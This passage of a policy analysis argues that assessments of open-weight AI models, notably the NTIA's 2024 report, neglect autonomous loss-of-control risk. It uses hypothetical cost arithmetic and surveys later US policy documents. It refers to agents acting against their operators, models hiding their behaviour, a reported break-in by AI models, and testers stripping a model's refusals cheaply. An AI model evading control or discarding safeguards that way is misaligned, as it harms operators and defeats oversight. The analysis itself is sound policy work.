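The same arithmetic works badly for a severe loss of control. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a one-in-500,000 increase in its probability would use up that margin, and nobody can estimate a change that small. The rule can show that the verdict depends on A, but it can't determine the verdict.

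In the third case, publishing adds $20 million of autonomous risk but lets outside researchers make agents safer, which saves $50 million. An assessor who looks only at misuse would wrongly tell the developer to keep the model closed. Leaving out autonomous risk favours openness only if A is positive. The assessor also has to count the research saving in either A or B, not both.

The NTIA set a more lenient test for government action, under which officials would consider restrictions only if marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. That amounts to restricting a model if

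M + A > k × B,

where k is some number above 1. The NTIA didn't choose one. If k were 1.5, the second case would not justify a restriction, because the risks total $125 million and the limit is $150 million. Leaving out A would change the government's decision only if A exceeded $70 million, instead of $20 million for the developer. An omission that misleads a developer may therefore make no difference to an official. The two can reasonably use different thresholds, since a legal restriction binds everyone and a developer's caution binds only itself.

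### Counting safety research without the risk it addresses

In several chapters, the NTIA counts safety research as a benefit of open weights. In the public safety chapter, it writes that academics, nonprofits and individuals can use open models to study security flaws, watermarking failures, and interpretability (how a model works internally). It later lists slower progress on safety and interpretability among the drawbacks of restricting weights, and better access for safety researchers among the benefits of promoting openness. It also expects open models to help researchers "grapple with future alignment issues".

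That last benefit, help with future alignment issues, is hard to reconcile with the NTIA's footnote on loss of control. The NTIA found loss of control too speculative to discuss in depth, but future alignment issues are a large part of why people worry about it.

Let L be the total expected loss from misaligned AI, open and closed. Suppose that publishing a model's weights reduces L by a share r, through research, and increases it by a share s, through copies that the developer can't correct. The net saving is

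(r − s) × L.

If L is $1 billion, r is 3% and s is 4.5%, research saves $30 million and the copies cost $45 million, for a net loss of $15 million. An assessor who counts only the research would report a gain of $30 million. The same L applies to both the benefit and the risk, so an assessor who sets L to zero because they think misalignment is imaginary must also value research on it at zero.

The NTIA's imbalance was milder than this, because the agency acknowledged that open weights might also bring control risks. It left open whether the benefits outweighed those risks, so its overall assessment did not include a one-sided estimate. Much of the research it had in mind concerns bias, watermarks or software flaws, and would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control. The imbalance applies only to the work on alignment and some of the work on interpretability. The NTIA gave no figures,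 so nobody can calculate how far the imbalance affected its conclusion.

Kapoor and Bommasani also count safety research as a benefit while setting AI takeover aside. They call weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety, partly because companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Built-in safeguards can also interfere with research. Park and colleagues (2022), for example, simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

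Kapoor and Bommasani also explain that some research requires more than a model's weights. To learn how a model picks up and amplifies biases, researchers need its training data, which many open releases leave out. This slightly reduces the benefits of releasing weights. Their framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so they reach no verdict that the imbalance could affect, but it matters to readers who use their list of benefits and their misuse analysis to weigh the two themselves.

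### Remedies that work only against misuse

The scope of an assessment also affects which safeguards its writers consider sufficient. Most of the measures the NTIA suggests for dangerous models would protect more against misuse than against harmful behaviour by the model itself.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on autonomous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release | Gives criminals less help | Removes some abilities but leaves the model's tendencies much the same |
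| Limiting access to datasets about weapons | Keeps the knowledge from would-be attackers and from models | Very little |
| Restricting dangerous materials | Makes it harder to build a weapon | Very little for most harms, such as deleting a company's records |
| Better email filters | Stop some fraud | Stop the same messages if an agent sends them unprompted |
| Making vulnerable systems more resilient | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
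| Restricting access to the weights | Keeps the model from some malicious users | Prevents copies that the developer can't switch off |

The measures in the last three rows help with both risks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that many defences don't depend on who or what causes the harm. When developers of open models filter training data, as Moonshot did with material on hacking, their approach most resembles the measures in the first two rows. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to have a more lasting effect on a model's knowledge than on its tendencies.

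A remedy that reduces only M can make omitting A more serious. Suppose a model has a B of $100 million, an M of $120 million and an A of $45 million. The developer should withhold the weights whether or not it considers autonomous risk. The developer then filters the training data, which halves the misuse risk to $60 million but also makes the model a little less useful, lowering the benefit to $95 million. Considering misuse alone, the developer should clearly publish. But the two risks total $105 million, which still exceeds the benefit, so the developer should keep the model closed.

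The example assumes that filtering leaves A unchanged, but in practice a model that knows less about hacking can also do less damage on its own initiative. If the filter brought A below $35 million, publishing would be right after all. The developer would have to test for this, and an assessor who had left out autonomous risk would see no need for the test.

The NTIA wrote that the most effective way to reduce a risk will often lie "downstream of the model weights", with the people and companies that use a model. This principle suits agents well and would support, for example, rules on what an agent may spend or delete. But the NTIA's examples were about phishing, misinformation and weapons.

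### Why the advice of 2024 might have been the same

The NTIA would probably still have recommended "monitor and prepare" if it had given loss of control a full chapter, because its threshold for intervening was high. It had already declined to judge whether open models did more harm than good, and one more uncertain risk would not have settled that question. Agents were weak in 2024, so the models companies were publishing then added little loss-of-control risk. Restrictions would also have prevented some of the research that officials needed.

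A wider scope would have affected the monitoring more, because officials would have had a plan to consult when agents improved. The recommendation was also based only on the evidence available in July 2024, so although it was reasonable then, it may not suit the models of late 2026.

Another objection is that a full account of autonomous AI risk might count against powerful models in general. The decision rule compares open release with closed release, so it can't show whether the developer should offer the model at all. The next table adds the option of not offering the model, again with hypothetical amounts in millions of dollars.

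| Option | Benefits | Harms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer no model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed release | 300 | 350 | −50 |
| Open release | 400 | 430 | −30 |

Publishing the weights adds $100 million in benefits and $80 million in harms, so it passes the marginal test. But open and closed release are both worse than no release. If much of the $350 million in harm comes from closed agents that act against their operators' wishes, an assessor who includes autonomous risk should recommend limits on closed models too. In that case, leaving out autonomous risk makes AI look safer overall but does not necessarily favour openness.

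A CNAS report on Chinese AI (2026) similarly recommends judging risk by what Chinese systems can do, not only by how far they trail American ones.

Governments can restrict closed models as well. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an order that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026, requiring a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. No company could have switched off an open model in the same way.

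### Benefits that a misuse assessment leaves out

A narrow scope can also be unfair to open models. Under Kapoor and Bommasani's framework, an analyst gives open models credit for helping people defend against misuse, but not for helping them defend against an agent that nobody told to attack. Hugging Face received the second kind of help in July 2026, when it used an open-weight model to contain the break-in by OpenAI's models.

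Open models may also reduce the risk of many systems failing together. Kapoor and Bommasani warn about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on the same model. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exposed computers across the world because so many used similar processors. Companies can customise an open model more freely, so products built on it may behave less alike. If those products are agents, a hidden fault in the model could affect fewer of them, or show up at different times.

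The benefit is uncertain, though. The NTIA points out that an open model could create a monoculture of its own if enough people adopted it. Customising a model may not remove a fault in the original, and it can introduce new ones.

Outside audits are a more direct benefit. According to the NTIA, access to weights allows neutral organisations to check a developer's safety tests, although thorough testing also requires data and source code. Auditors could look for signs that a model hides its behaviour, which a company with a product to sell might miss or play down. The NTIA discusses audits at some length, but an assessor weighing only misuse has no reason to count what audits might reveal about a model's own tendencies.

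### Early readings of the NTIA report

The NTIA limited its advice to current models and said the government should keep watching for new risks. These limits are easy to find because they are part of the recommendation. The advice was also limited in its coverage of loss of control, which received only a footnote.

In a commentary published the week the NTIA report came out, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the report as "supporting open models", but also explained the monitoring plan and quoted the NTIA's view that nobody could yet tell whether the risks were greater than the benefits. It noted that the government would have to meet a "relatively high standard" before restricting anything. The summary was fair and fairly careful, but it listed the areas the NTIA had covered as public safety, geopolitics, society and competition without mentioning that the report had barely discussed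 the evasion of human control, so readers who relied on it alone would not have learned of this gap.

Less careful readers could miss more of the qualifications. For example, a lobbyist opposing a state bill on open models could mislead legislators by accurately quoting the NTIA's advice that the government should not restrict weights, but leaving off the words "at this time". Legislators would find it harder to notice that the footnote was missing, because they would have no reason to look for it in the glossary.

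### The AI Action Plan of 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says open models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics run rigorous experiments. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

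The section leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers and asks the government to create a "supportive environment". Its recommendations include better access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. It lists no risks and has no marginal-risk test or thresholds at which officials would reconsider this approach.

A year before the plan, the NTIA had recommended monitoring the risks of open models. The plan told the agency to bring companies and other interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt these models. In terms of the NTIA's own three options, the government had moved from monitoring openness towards promoting it.

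Some of the concerns behind monitoring remain elsewhere in the plan. According to another section, experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan therefore calls for a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and for federal agencies to develop better ways of evaluating models. But it presents unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other high-stakes work, and the open-weight section doesn't address what happens when anyone can download a model whose behaviour experts can't predict.

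The 2024 texts do not account for all of this. The plan repeats some of their arguments for openness, but these were already common. It also praises President Trump for rescinding the executive order that had led to the NTIA report, so its drafters were hardly following the NTIA's lead. They were also worried about China. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the support for open models was somewhat surprising because some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from knowledge that the United States shared.

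### The House report of November 2026

By November 2026, American politicians were more worried about China's open models than about America's. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a statement announcing the findings, the inquiry focused on the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether their developers copied abilities from American models without permission.

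This scope is wider than misuse in some ways. The chairs warn about commercial dependence on China and about the influence of developers who "answer to Beijing". They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and cost billions of dollars to remove. On cyberattacks, they are concerned about people misusing a model. They report that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, listed under the company's older name, Zhipu, can build complete attacks on its own. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the model's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%.

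None of the report's five main findings is about loss of control. The last comes closest, with a warning that the behaviour of Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". An unexpected tendency to evade oversight would fit that description, but Bot Mutiny instead cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject.

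The NTIA was confident that the lag between closed and open models would leave time to react, and its monitoring plan depended on that lag. The two committees have since undermined that confidence by concluding that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead over Chinese models in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

The chairs did not oppose open-weight models in general. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of their 12 recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. These measures make sense if the danger comes from a model's country of origin, but they do much less about misalignment. An American company could publish a model that violates its operators' limits, and replacing a Chinese model with that one would not reduce the risk from runaway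 agents.

Two of the other recommendations would help with autonomous AI risk, whatever the chairs' reasons for proposing them: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components inside a product. If researchers discovered a dangerous fault in a popular open model, its users could respond only if they knew they were running it, which isn't always obvious. Bot Mutiny reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot, and that the public found out only after an independent developer recognised it.

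DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Six months is much shorter than the nine years in the hypothetical case of a fault nobody can recall, which suggests that a well-run company could limit the damage once it knew about the problem. But DoorDash was answering questions from Congress about models it had already identified, and finding all the other users may be the slowest part of a real recall.
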